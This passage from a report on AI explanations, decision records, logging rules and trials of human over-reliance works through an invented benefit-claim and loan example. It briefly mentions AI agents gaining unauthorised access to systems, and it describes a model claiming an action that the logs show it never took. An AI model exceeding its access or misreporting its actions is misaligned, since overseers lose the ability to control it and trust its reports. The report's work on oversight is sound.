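The agency can go further and take the rule away from the model altogether:

1. The model lists every passage that states a walking distance, with its date, author, page and exact words.
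2. Software confirms that the words appear on that page.
3. Separate code, which people at the agency wrote, selects the latest medical evidence and compares the distance with 50 metres.
4. The code records each step and sends the result to the caseworker.

For this claimant, the code would select the consultant's 40 metres and report that the claimant meets the rule. Its record of step 3 is faithful by construction, because the computer carried out exactly the operations it lists. The cover sheet can't affect that step, since the code never receives it.

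The cover sheet could still affect step 1 if it made the model less likely to list the September letter. The code would then compare 200 metres with 50 and reach the wrong result, though its record would show no error. The agency therefore has to run step 1 on files with and without the cover sheet and count the passages missing from the lists. It also needs authority for the rule that the latest evidence prevails, which will sometimes be wrong, for example when a new letter repeats an old measurement. A caseworker should handle files with conflicting evidence and questions of interpretation that code can't settle. The system still contains a trained model, so the AI Act's exclusion for purely human-written rules would not apply.

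### Which legal tests a trace could meet

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) gives a test for whether a record can settle a factual question. Some procedure must be able to get the right answer from the record in every case within the question's scope. The paper is about records of what AI agents did, but the test also applies to reasoning traces. Suppose the model writes identical traces for two claimants, but the earlier refusal changed the recommendation for only one of them. No procedure that uses only the trace can tell the two cases apart, so a trace alone can't settle whether the earlier refusal changed the recommendation.

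The legal tests differ in which claim they depend on. On their wording, a trace could contribute as follows:

| Rule | Claim it mainly depends on | Could a trace meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Argument | It can help, if the deployer also knows what the trace may leave out |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Argument and warning | Not alone, because reviewers also need evidence that the trace omits |
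| AI Act, Article 26 | Warning | It can support monitoring, alongside checks on results |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Argument | It can help draft the main elements of the decision, but the agency must describe the system's role from its own records |
| GDPR, as read in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | Cause | No, because the person must learn which procedure and principles the company actually applied |
| US medical software rule | Argument | Possibly, if a clinician can check every step against the patient's data and medical sources |
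| US credit rule | Cause | No, because the lender must state the factors it actually considered or scored |

If a rule depends on what caused a decision, the deployer can still meet it with evidence other than the reasoning trace, such as tests that change the inputs or a scoring rule that runs as code.

Accountability may also depend on whether people can inspect an AI system's reasoning. O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that AI that people can't monitor undermines accountability, and that advances in capability must not come at the expense of scrutiny. They wrote after a series of incidents in which AI agents gained unauthorised access to computer systems, so they are mainly concerned with using traces to spot warning signs. Gervais and Nay, by contrast, would use existing legal doctrines to attribute the conduct of AI systems to identifiable people and organisations,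 without treating the systems as legal persons. The agency would then be responsible for a wrongful refusal whether or not anyone could read the model's reasoning.

The two positions are compatible. Liability gives the agency a reason to prevent wrongful refusals, but its investigators still need evidence of how they happen, and readable traces can suggest where to look. *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models* (Percy and d'Avila Garcez, 2026) recommends more emphasis on monitoring outcomes, which would help when traces omit a factor that affected the decision. If appeals succeed far more often for claimants with an earlier refusal on file, the agency has grounds to investigate even if no trace mentions those refusals.

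### A rule for each claim

A reasoning trace alone is not an adequate explanation of what caused an output. It can still be useful under these rules:

- **Cause:** Never present a trace as the reason the system produced an output. State only causes that tests on that output have confirmed, and test for likely causes that the trace omits.
- **Argument:** Use a trace as a draft. Before it supports a decision, a person must check its facts and calculations, search the file for contrary evidence, and be willing to defend the conclusion as their own.
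- **Warning:** Investigate when a trace shows an improper reason or a contradiction. Never skip or shorten a check because the trace looks clean.

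## Assembling the information that travels with each output

*Explanation metadata* are the data fields that come with a single output and help a reader interpret, check or contest it. For example, a caseworker can safely use a reasoning trace as a draft only if the screen shows that it is a trace, whether it is complete, and which causes of the recommendation someone has tested. Readers also learn little from a list of factors without knowing its reference group, or from a confidence score without knowing the cases it is based on.

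### The fields

| Field | Question it answers | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Which system produced this? | Nobody can rerun the case, and errors from a faulty update look random |
| Time | Which facts and rules applied then? | A letter that arrived later makes a sound output look careless |
| Inputs used and missing | What did the model have to go on? | A failed scan looks like a file with no evidence in it |
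| Output | What exactly does the model predict? | An officer mistakes an 82% chance of repayment for a risk of default |
| Confidence, its meaning and the population behind it | How often are outputs like this right, and for whom? | A caseworker applies a score from physical claims to a psychiatric one |
| Warning of unfamiliar input | Does this case resemble the ones the provider tested? | A case outside the intended purpose passes as routine |
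| Explanation, method and reference group | Compared with whom did these factors matter? | Two letters give different main reasons and nobody can tell why |
| Sources quoted | Where can the reader check this? | The caseworker searches sixty pages or takes the quotation on trust |
| Status of the reasoning trace | Is it full, summarised or absent? | A summariser's omission looks like the model's |
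| Reviewer's action | Who decided, and on what grounds? | Careful agreement looks the same as a reflex |

The record should give a reason for each empty field, distinguishing "passed", "failed to run", "not applicable" and "withheld by the provider". Otherwise, a user who sees no warning of unfamiliar input on the screen cannot tell whether the check found nothing, whether it crashed, or whether the provider never built one.

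Deployers are most likely to neglect the field that records the reviewer's action, because filling it in takes staff time. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisational chart does not prove oversight. It calls for evidence including a named reviewer, that person's authority, the trigger for stepping in and the escalation route.

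Medicare's WISeR pilot, which uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance, shows why it is useful to store the AI's original output alongside the final decision. In Texas, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the AI approved 62 percent of requests, and the figure rose to 84 percent after clinicians reviewed them. The clinicians approved more than half of the requests the AI had not. An agency that stored only final decisions could not tell how many approvals came from the clinicians' review.

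### A complete record for the loan

In this invented record, the officer sees items marked "screen" immediately and can open items marked "request" with a click. The bank only stores items marked "archive".

| Field | Content | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | LoanRisk 4.2.1, in use since 5 October 2026 | Archive |
| Time | 1 December 2026, 10:42 | Request |
| Main inputs | Missed payments in two years: 2; debt repayments: 45% of income; years in current job: 8 | Screen |
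| Missing inputs | Monthly rent is blank, so the model used €850. Any rent from €400 to €1,500 gives a risk between 17% and 20% | Request |
| Output | Estimated chance of default within twelve months: 18%. Officers review everything above 15% | Screen |
| Confidence | Of 1,200 borrowers with estimates from 16% to 20%, 17% defaulted (margin of error: 2 points) | Screen |
| Population | This bank's loans from January to September 2025. Refused applicants are not in the figures | Request |
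| Unfamiliar input | Passed: 14 range rules and an outlier detector | Request |
| Explanation | Average applicant 10%; missed payments +6 points; debt +4; years in job −2; everything else 0 in total | Screen |
| Method and reference group | Shapley values, compared with all applicants in 2025. Missed payments are also the main factor compared with applicants who narrowly qualified | Request |
| Tested changes | With one missed payment: 14%. With none: 11% | Screen |
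| Sources | Credit report of 28 November, page 2; payslips for September to November | Request |
| Reasoning trace | Not applicable: this model writes none | Archive |
| Reviewer's action | Officer 214 opened the case at 10:47, found that one missed payment was the bank's own mistake, corrected it, reran the model (14%) and approved the loan at 11:05 | Archive |

The rerun gets its own record, linked to this one. If the bank overwrote the 18 percent with 14 percent, it would lose the evidence that its payment data contained an error.

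Only items that could change the officer's next step belong on the screen. Items that help an officer who already has a doubt can open on request, and the archive is for auditors, engineers and appeals. An item can move up a layer if the case calls for it. The missing rent stays off the screen here because no plausible rent would bring the risk below 15 percent. If a plausible rent could, the officer would need to see at once that the figure was missing and ask for the lease.

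Putting everything on the screen would make the record harder to use. Officers would have less time for the file, and the extra reading time can cancel the benefit of a good explanation, as the earlier cost example showed. Each added warning also makes the others less effective. If a screen has ten independent warnings and each goes off falsely on 5 percent of ordinary applications, about 40 percent of ordinary applications will show at least one false warning. Officers will soon click past warnings, including important ones.

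### What changes for the benefit claim

The agency can use the same fields, but most of them need different contents:

- **Version:** The record also needs the instructions given to the model, the sampling settings and the version of the software that reads scanned letters. A change in any of these can change the recommendation.
- **Inputs:** A list of documents replaces the row of values. It marks unreadable pages and shows whether the model received the cover sheet.
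- **Confidence:** "All ten runs agreed. In 600 recent claims where this happened, 88% of recommendations matched senior caseworkers' decisions."
- **Explanation:** The results of tests on this claim replace the list of factors, for example "Without the cover sheet, the recommendation changes to grant". If nobody ran such a test, the field should read "not tested".
- **Sources:** Each quotation has a document, page and date, and a mark showing whether software found those words on that page. Contrary evidence goes here too, so the September letter appears beside the March assessment.
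- **Reasoning trace:** "Summary by a different model. Not evidence of what caused the recommendation."

The first screen should show the evidence against the output, and users should be able to click through to the trace summary. Many products would probably do the reverse, since the summary reads better.

### Logging under the AI Act

Much of this record overlaps with the logs that the AI Act requires. Under Article 12 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*), high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider after sale and by the deployer. Article 12 sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. For other high-risk systems, the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record,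 according to appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping*.

Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the duty covers logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control", so an agency whose provider holds the logs may have nothing to keep. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires.

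Six months would be too short in both invented cases. The bank can't check a twelve-month default estimate until a year has passed, and a benefit appeal can easily take longer than six months. The agency should keep each record at least until the claimant can no longer appeal.

### The two draft logging standards

Two unfinished standards add detail. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes ISO/IEC 24970 as the international technical specification and prEN 18229-1 as its adaptation to the AI Act. In June 2026, the international draft had reached its final voting stage and the European one had just gone out for comment.

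Under the definition of traceability in the draft of prEN 18229-1 sent to national standards bodies for comment, logs must allow an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The definition does not mention caseworkers or claimants, so a log could satisfy it without helping anyone find out why the system recommended refusing a particular claim.

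The draft's rule on how long logs must last is more useful to a deployer. If a hazard could cause irreversible harm, logs must last until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause. It also helps that the draft counts an expected change that does not happen as an "event", because a system could then log that a caseworker never opened a document it had flagged.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an earlier draft of the international standard, lists the typical parts of a log entry: a timestamp, the component or person it came from, a code for the type of event, the data and a severity level. It gives a user override as an example of an event type and includes inputs outside the system's domain among the triggers for logging. But according to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), the draft mostly requires logs to contain information about technical errors, such as error codes, retries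 and recovery steps. The benefit system's refusal would produce no error code, because the software worked as designed.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, versions and errors are not enough, because many serious failures come from confusion about who was supposed to check or decide. It proposes also recording when authority passes between people and the system, where people exercised oversight, how they corrected mistakes and who owned the final decision. The paper illustrates this with an invented hiring process and one public case, so we don't yet know how well the scheme works in a busy office. Deployers can at least record who owned the final decision with almost no effort.

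### A taxonomy for the documents behind the record

Some information is the same for every output from a given version, so the record should link to it instead of repeating it. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), also known as ISO/IEC 12792, gives organisations a common vocabulary for this material. The table of contents in DIN's *Informationstechnologie* (2026), the German edition, shows four levels:

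- Context: effects on work, consumers and the environment.
- System: intended purposes, capabilities, limitations, and recommended and excluded uses.
- Model: the type of technology, the features it extracts from the inputs, and any other models it depends on.
- Dataset: where the data came from, their biases and how someone prepared them.

A bank can use the taxonomy as a checklist when it buys a system, but it would still have to decide which items its officers need. DIN's *Application-Oriented Transparency Requirements for AI Systems* (2026) organises that choice around questions such as what to disclose, why, to whom, how and when, with Article 13 as a worked example.

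### Two schemes from health care

American hospitals have had something close to a mandatory system-level label. Since January 2025, certified health-record software that offers a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users, including the developer, funder, intended use, training data and validation results. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that users must be able to reach a plain-language description "via direct display, drill down, or link out", which is in effect a layered display.

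The requirement ends on 28 December 2026 under a rule called HTI-5, which the federal health IT office, ONC, finalised in October. Nonalgorithmic reports that ONC gave three reasons for the removal. Clinicians rarely opened the labels during care, compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. When it proposed the rule, ONC also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*.

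ONC was probably right that clinicians seldom use the label. None of its 31 attributes explains why the software flagged a particular patient, so they have little reason to open it. But a large majority of the public comments opposed removing it, and some pointed out that its real readers were the hospital staff who buy tools and monitor their safety. The California Attorney General (2026) compared it to a nutrition label, which people mostly read before they buy. Low use at the bedside is a reason to keep the label off clinicians' screens, and hospitals can still require vendors to provide the same 31 items by contract.

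Once an AI-written diagnosis enters a patient's record, the next hospital may mistake it for a doctor's. Health Level Seven (HL7), which maintains FHIR, a widely used format for exchanging health records, has a draft guide on AI transparency that describes how to tag such entries as AI output. A linked provenance record can name the system and any clinician who checked the result.

The tag belongs to a single output, so it complements the source attributes. It shows where an entry came from but doesn't indicate whether the entry is correct. It is also easy to lose. A doctor who copies one AI-written sentence into a new note may create an entry with no tag. The agency faces the same risk when a caseworker pastes part of a trace into a decision letter.

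### Systems that take actions

Suppose the agency lets its system request missing documents. The model's output includes the sentence "I have asked the consultant for an updated letter," but the mail server's log contains no such message. Because the model generated that statement, it has the same weaknesses as a reasoning trace, and only the log is evidence of what the system did.

The software that carries out each action should therefore write the log entry, including the exact request, the permission it used and the result. The model should not be able to edit the log. The deployer should also block any route to the outside world that bypasses logging, since the log will omit actions taken that way.

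Logs are also incomplete, since an entry such as "appointment cancelled, 14:10" doesn't include the reason. The model's account may suggest a reason that an investigator can test. The reviewer's screen should show what the log records and alert the reviewer whenever the model's account differs from it.

### Personal data, secrets and gaming

A reasoning trace on a benefit claim copies medical details into a new place, often with weaker access controls than the case file. It may also add guesses that no doctor wrote, for example that a claimant who takes a certain drug is probably depressed. The agency can reduce the privacy risk by storing references to documents instead of copies, and by deleting traces once the time for appeals has passed. It has to keep the documents for just as long, or nobody can rerun the claim. It can keep statistics without names for longer.

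Providers may overstate how much information trade secrecy justifies them in withholding. A version number, the applicant's own data and the name of a reference group reveal almost nothing about how to build the model. Full traces are more sensitive because a competitor could train a model on a large collection of them. If an affected person has a legal right to the information, the provider may have to show it to a court or authority, as in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

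Applicants may also use the reasons they receive to improve their scores. That is harmless if the change lowers the real risk, as paying off a debt usually does. But if the model penalises applications made after midnight, an applicant can wait until morning and score better without becoming less risky. The bank should remove such an input rather than hide it, because hiding it leaves the flaw in the model. Unlimited testing is a more serious problem, because someone who can try thousands of invented applications can find the easiest way past the threshold or build a copy of the model. The bank can limit the number of trials and still give every refused applicant specific reasons and a few tested changes.

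Reviewers can game a record too. If managers set a minimum review time, caseworkers can leave files open while they do something else.

### Contract terms

A provider that withholds a field today may agree to supply it before the deployer signs. The deployer can ask for these terms:

- Every output carries the exact model version, and every empty field carries a reason.
- The deployer receives its own copy of the logs in a documented format, including after the contract ends.
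- Each confidence score comes with the population, dates and definition of "right" behind it, and with separate results for named groups.
- The provider keeps old versions available for reruns with changed inputs until the time for appeals has passed.
- The provider supplies system-level facts, such as the 31 source attributes, at purchase and again with every update.
- The provider discloses confidential material to courts, supervisors and appeal bodies that are entitled to it.
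- The deployer can suspend use and payment if required fields stop arriving.

If the provider refuses to supply this information, the deployer can still record the time, the inputs it sent, the output and the reviewer's action, and can estimate confidence from cases it has already decided. It can't reconstruct the exact version of a hosted model or a trace it never received. An agency that can't get the version should not use the system for claims that people may appeal, because it could never show that a rerun used the same model.

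## Testing whether people decide better with the information

An agency could receive every field in the record without its caseworkers making better decisions. To find out whether a given item helps, the agency has to run a trial that compares caseworkers who see it with caseworkers who don't.

### Setting up the trial

The agency assigns its caseworkers at random to groups, called *arms*, that see different screens:

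| Arm | What caseworkers see |
|---|---|
| No AI | The claim file |
| Output only | The file and the recommendation |
| Confidence | File, recommendation and "88% of recommendations like this were right" |
| Evidence | File, recommendation and quoted passages for and against it |
| Trace | File, recommendation and a summary of the model's reasoning |

The confidence, evidence and trace arms each add one item to the output, so the agency can attribute any difference from the output-only arm to that item. The no-AI arm shows whether the system helps at all.

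The participants should be the agency's own caseworkers, with complete files, their usual tools and the usual twenty minutes. The test needs claims with known answers, such as ones that senior caseworkers have decided again from scratch. Every claim should appear in every arm so that no arm gets easier claims, but no caseworker should see the same claim twice.

The agency also has to decide how many of the outputs in the trial will be wrong. If the system is right 90 percent of the time, a random sample of 100 claims will include only about ten wrong outputs, which is too few to measure how often caseworkers catch them. The agency should add more of the system's real mistakes without telling caseworkers how many there are. A trial without any wrong outputs can't measure over-reliance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* showed participants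 only correct advice, a limitation noted in the paper, so any increase in how often they accepted it would look like an improvement.

Some of the planned errors should be omissions. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two kinds of automation bias: following wrong advice despite contrary evidence, and failing to act because the system gave no prompt. A caseworker who overlooks the September letter because the system didn't list it makes the second kind of error.

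The agency should choose its measures and pass marks before it sees any results. It should also record the time spent on each file. An assessor may eventually ask for the same evidence under the draft European standard on human oversight.

### Counting both kinds of mistake

Suppose caseworkers in two arms of a trial decide the same 200 claims. The system's recommendation is wrong in 40 of them. Each recommendation is either "grant" or "refuse", so rejecting a wrong one produces the right decision.

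| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted, of 160 | 135 | 150 |
| Wrong outputs accepted, of 40 | 22 | 30 |
| Wrong outputs caught, of 40 | 18 | 10 |
| Correct decisions, of 200 | 153 (76.5%) | 160 (80%) |
| Over-reliance (share of wrong outputs accepted) | 55% | 75% |
| Under-reliance (share of right outputs rejected) | 16% | 6% |

A provider could truthfully advertise that explanations raised caseworkers' accuracy from 76.5 to 80 percent, even though the system reaches 80 percent without review and caseworkers who saw explanations caught 10 errors instead of 18. Accuracy rose mostly because the explanations persuaded caseworkers to agree with the system.

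Whether explanations raise accuracy depends on the share of wrong outputs in the trial. If half the outputs had been wrong and caseworkers had still accepted right and wrong ones at the same rates, accuracy would have been 65 percent without explanations and 59 percent with them. Accuracy would be equal in the two arms if about 32 percent of outputs were wrong. The agency should therefore report over-reliance and under-reliance separately, then calculate accuracy for the error rate it expects in live use. It should also weight the two kinds of mistake by the harm they cause, and count wrongful refusals separately, since either kind of mistake can lead to one.

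With only 40 wrong outputs per arm, the 20-point rise in over-reliance has a margin of error of about 20 points, so it could be due to chance. With 200, the margin would be about 9 points. Decisions by the same caseworker also tend to be similar, so recruiting more caseworkers is better than giving each one more files.

A caseworker who accepts an output hasn't necessarily relied on it, because they may have reached the same answer alone. A stricter method is to record the person's decision before and after they see the output. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* to measure two things: how often people who were initially wrong switched to a correct output, and how often people who were initially right kept their answer when the output was wrong. Ideally, both rates would be 100 percent.

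### Reviewers with AI compared with AI alone

The worked example follows a common pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.23 standard deviations. Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference.

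The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. Vaccaro and colleagues cite one team that used the same interface for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. In classifying birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. A likely reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to overrule the AI. If an agency's caseworkers in the no-AI arm do much worse than the system alone, the agency shouldn't expect their review to add accuracy.

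In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated their work for generative AI in October 2026, using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. People with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53, but fell short of whichever did better alone, people or AI, by 0.35. This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone. That finding is exploratory, since experiments with explanations may also differ from the rest in other ways. Over-reliance could also have increased despite the gains, as in the worked example, where accuracy rose while caseworkers caught fewer errors.

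### Whether an explanation exposes a faulty model

The clearest test so far is a randomised trial that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. In it, 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with respiratory failure from case descriptions and chest X-rays. Some of the AI predictions came from an ordinary model and some from a deliberately biased one. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the areas the model had used. Without AI, clinicians were right 73 percent of the time, and their accuracy changed as follows:

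| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps' apparent benefit with the biased model could be due to chance. The results are consistent with a benefit of up to about 7 points, but even that would leave clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

The heat maps did contain clues to the bias. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, a University of Michigan news report by Malcom and Smith, describes a biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. The explanations highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. To catch the bias, a clinician had to recognise that the model was relying on bone, that bone density indicates age, and that age alone is a poor reason to diagnose pneumonia. A faithful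 explanation can fail because readers have to do too much work to find the problem.

Heat maps may also add little when the model is sound. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5 percent when they also saw a heat map. The second increase was not statistically significant.

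Showing people a model's formula can also fail to improve their decisions. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 lay people predicted New York apartment prices. Everyone saw the same model predictions, but some participants also saw the formula behind them, which added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who saw a formula with only two inputs were best at guessing what the model would predict, but they were no more likely than other participants to follow the model when doing so would have helped them.

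One test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model's price for it was far too high. Participants who could see the model's formula corrected this price less than those who couldn't. The likely cause is information overload, since the difference nearly disappeared in the fourth experiment, when the screen pointed out that the apartment was unusual. Even a bank with a readable points table should therefore test whether its officers notice unusual applications.

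### What people take from a confidence score

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The workers were right 65 percent of the time on their own, and the model 75 percent. When shown how often the model was right about similar people, the workers sensibly switched to its answer more often in cases where its confidence was above 80 percent, but their final answers were no more accurate.

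The reason is that when the model was unsure, the workers were usually unsure too, so their own answers were no better. When it was confident, they seldom disagreed with it anyway. A low score is therefore more useful to a caseworker who can ask the consultant for a new letter than to one who can only reread the same file.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues showed feature attributions instead of confidence scores. The attributions did not help people judge when to follow the model, but only nine people saw them, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

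Most language models answer in prose without a tested confidence score, and people are poor at judging from the prose how reliable an answer is. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people estimated the chance that a model's answer was right. When they saw the models' ordinary explanations, they tended to overestimate accuracy, and their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.6, barely better than guessing. The models' own probabilities had an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78.

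Longer explanations raised people's confidence without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In cases where an answer began "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure" in line with the model's own probability, people's estimates of whether the answer was right were better calibrated and ranked the answers better, but their own answers to the questions did not improve. The models tested are now old, and a newer model's probabilities may be less informative, so an agency would have to base the wording on accuracy it has measured itself.

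### Language-model reasons and citations

Several recent trials have tested language-model explanations on professionals. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, each on the same 20 cases:

| Output | Model's top diagnosis right | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
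|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was correct. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, by 12.2 points over working without AI and 7.2 points over seeing only the diagnosis.

Radiologists shown the reasoning followed wrong advice about as often as those shown only the diagnosis, so most of their gain must have come from accepting right advice, which they also received more often. This supports a narrower conclusion than that of Spitzer and colleagues, who say the reasoning helped radiologists identify errors. The gain remained when the researchers adjusted statistically for whether the advice was correct, but not when they kept only cases in which all three outputs were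 right or all three were wrong. Accepting more right advice without accepting more wrong advice is still an improvement, but GPT-4 alone did better than any group of radiologists.

Citations can have a less welcome effect. Chanda and colleagues had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, first alone and then with a language model's answer and its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The physicians also judged whether the sources supported the answer:

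| | At least one source seemed to support the answer | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: switched to the model's answer | 76.9% | 34.0% |
| Physician right, model wrong: kept own answer | 34.8% | 92.0% |

When a source seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. The sample is small, and the researchers did not randomly assign the citations, so physicians who already doubted themselves may have been more likely to see support. Still, checking a citation protects reviewers only if they can tell real support from apparent support. For example, the physiotherapist's 200 metres would look like strong support for refusing the benefit claim.

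Raw reasoning traces have had less testing. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave difficult science and mathematics problems to high-school graduates, about 25 in each group. Half of the AI's answers were wrong.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75% | 54% |
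| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

In this table, people who saw the trace accepted wrong answers no more often than people who saw only the answer. That weakens the paper's conclusion that traces persuade people whether or not the answer is right. The finding that the trace didn't help people catch errors is better supported. People also found one-sided arguments, written afterwards by a different model, more helpful than traces for understanding how the AI reached its answer, so an agency shouldn't choose an explanation by asking staff which one they like.

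*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that explanations did help people catch errors on questions from the US law-school admission test. Language-model explanations raised agreement with right predictions from 62.5 to 89.2 percent and recovery from wrong ones from 27.5 to 47.5 percent. The result was probably better because these questions contain everything needed to answer them, so readers can check each step against the text. A caseworker can check a quoted passage in the same way, but not a letter that the explanation leaves out.

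Expertise also helps people catch a model's errors. In the randomised trial reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists found clinically significant false statements in 6.5 percent of the model's responses. Cardiologists overseeing the model usually caught such statements, and together they made fewer errors overall.

### What laboratory tasks leave out

Critics object that many of these experiments use lay people, who lack expertise and have little at stake. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis gives this objection some support, because it found that online crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did. Trials with lay people may therefore understate how much the information can help professionals.

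Expertise doesn't remove automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions presented as coming from an AI. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, which built up trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among the most experienced.

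Another common criticism is that an error rate of 12 in 40 is much higher than most deployers would accept. Frequent errors might make reviewers more careful, so that they catch more in the trial than they would at work. But reviewers at work can also consult a colleague or ask for another test, which might help them catch errors they would miss in the trial.

Test conditions can be artificial in smaller ways. Radiographers in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* viewed X-rays on their own devices and couldn't return to an earlier image until the end of an examination. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* gave trainee radiologists written descriptions instead of scans. It found that senior trainees were much less prone to automation bias, but the sample was only 20 people.

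The quality of the evidence is also a problem. The review of medical imaging that described the neurosurgeons rated only 8 studies, about one in six, as having a low risk of bias. Many trials also used models that are now obsolete. Newer models make fewer mistakes on such tasks, but reviewers may find the remaining mistakes harder to spot. Published trials are therefore most useful for showing how reviewers can go wrong. A deployer that wants to estimate its rate of over-reliance needs to run its own trial.

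### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to make reviewers decide before they see the output. This is a *cognitive forcing function*, which *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) describes as an intervention that interrupts quick judgement and makes people think analytically. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' third experiment, participants estimated all the prices before they learned about the model. Those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than participants had in the first two experiments.

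Deciding before seeing the model's advice doesn't fully protect people from being misled by it. The physicians in the dermatology study decided first and still abandoned 17 of the 48 correct answers that the model contradicted. Deciding first could also make good advice less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved diagnosis if doctors received them before forming a hypothesis but had little effect afterwards. A newer trial by Everett and colleagues found less difference. *AI Consilium* (2026) found that doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second.

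The main drawback is that a caseworker who has to decide the whole claim first saves no time by using the system. In a quicker version, the caseworker would answer one question, such as "What is the latest medical evidence on walking distance?", before seeing a recommended refusal. Answering it would lead them to the September letter and leave a record of their independent judgement.

Showing reasons on both sides takes less time. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, it was the only format that clearly raised acceptance of right answers while lowering acceptance of wrong ones by several points. But the drop, from 54 to 47 percent, could be due to chance, because each arm had only about 100 judgements of wrong answers. A model that has to argue against every output will also invent weak objections to good ones, which could increase under-reliance. The agency would do better to show real contrary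 passages from the file. Palod and colleagues also cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong answers.

Flagging unusual cases takes even less work, and it worked in the apartment experiment. It helps only with cases that a rule or detector recognises as unusual, and staff will ignore the flags if too many are false alarms.

There is less evidence on training. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that doctors benefit more from language models when they are trained in AI or use the model within a structured workflow. Practice on the system's own past errors, with immediate feedback, is probably more useful than general lessons about automation bias. Such practice takes staff away from their files, and the agency has to repeat it when an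 update changes the kinds of error the system makes.

Any remedy for over-reliance can make people more sceptical of correct outputs as well as wrong ones. Bo and colleagues, as summarised by Palod and colleagues, found that their interventions reduced over-reliance on language models but did not improve appropriate reliance. The agency should therefore test each remedy in a separate arm of the trial and reject any that reduces over-reliance only by increasing under-reliance about as much.

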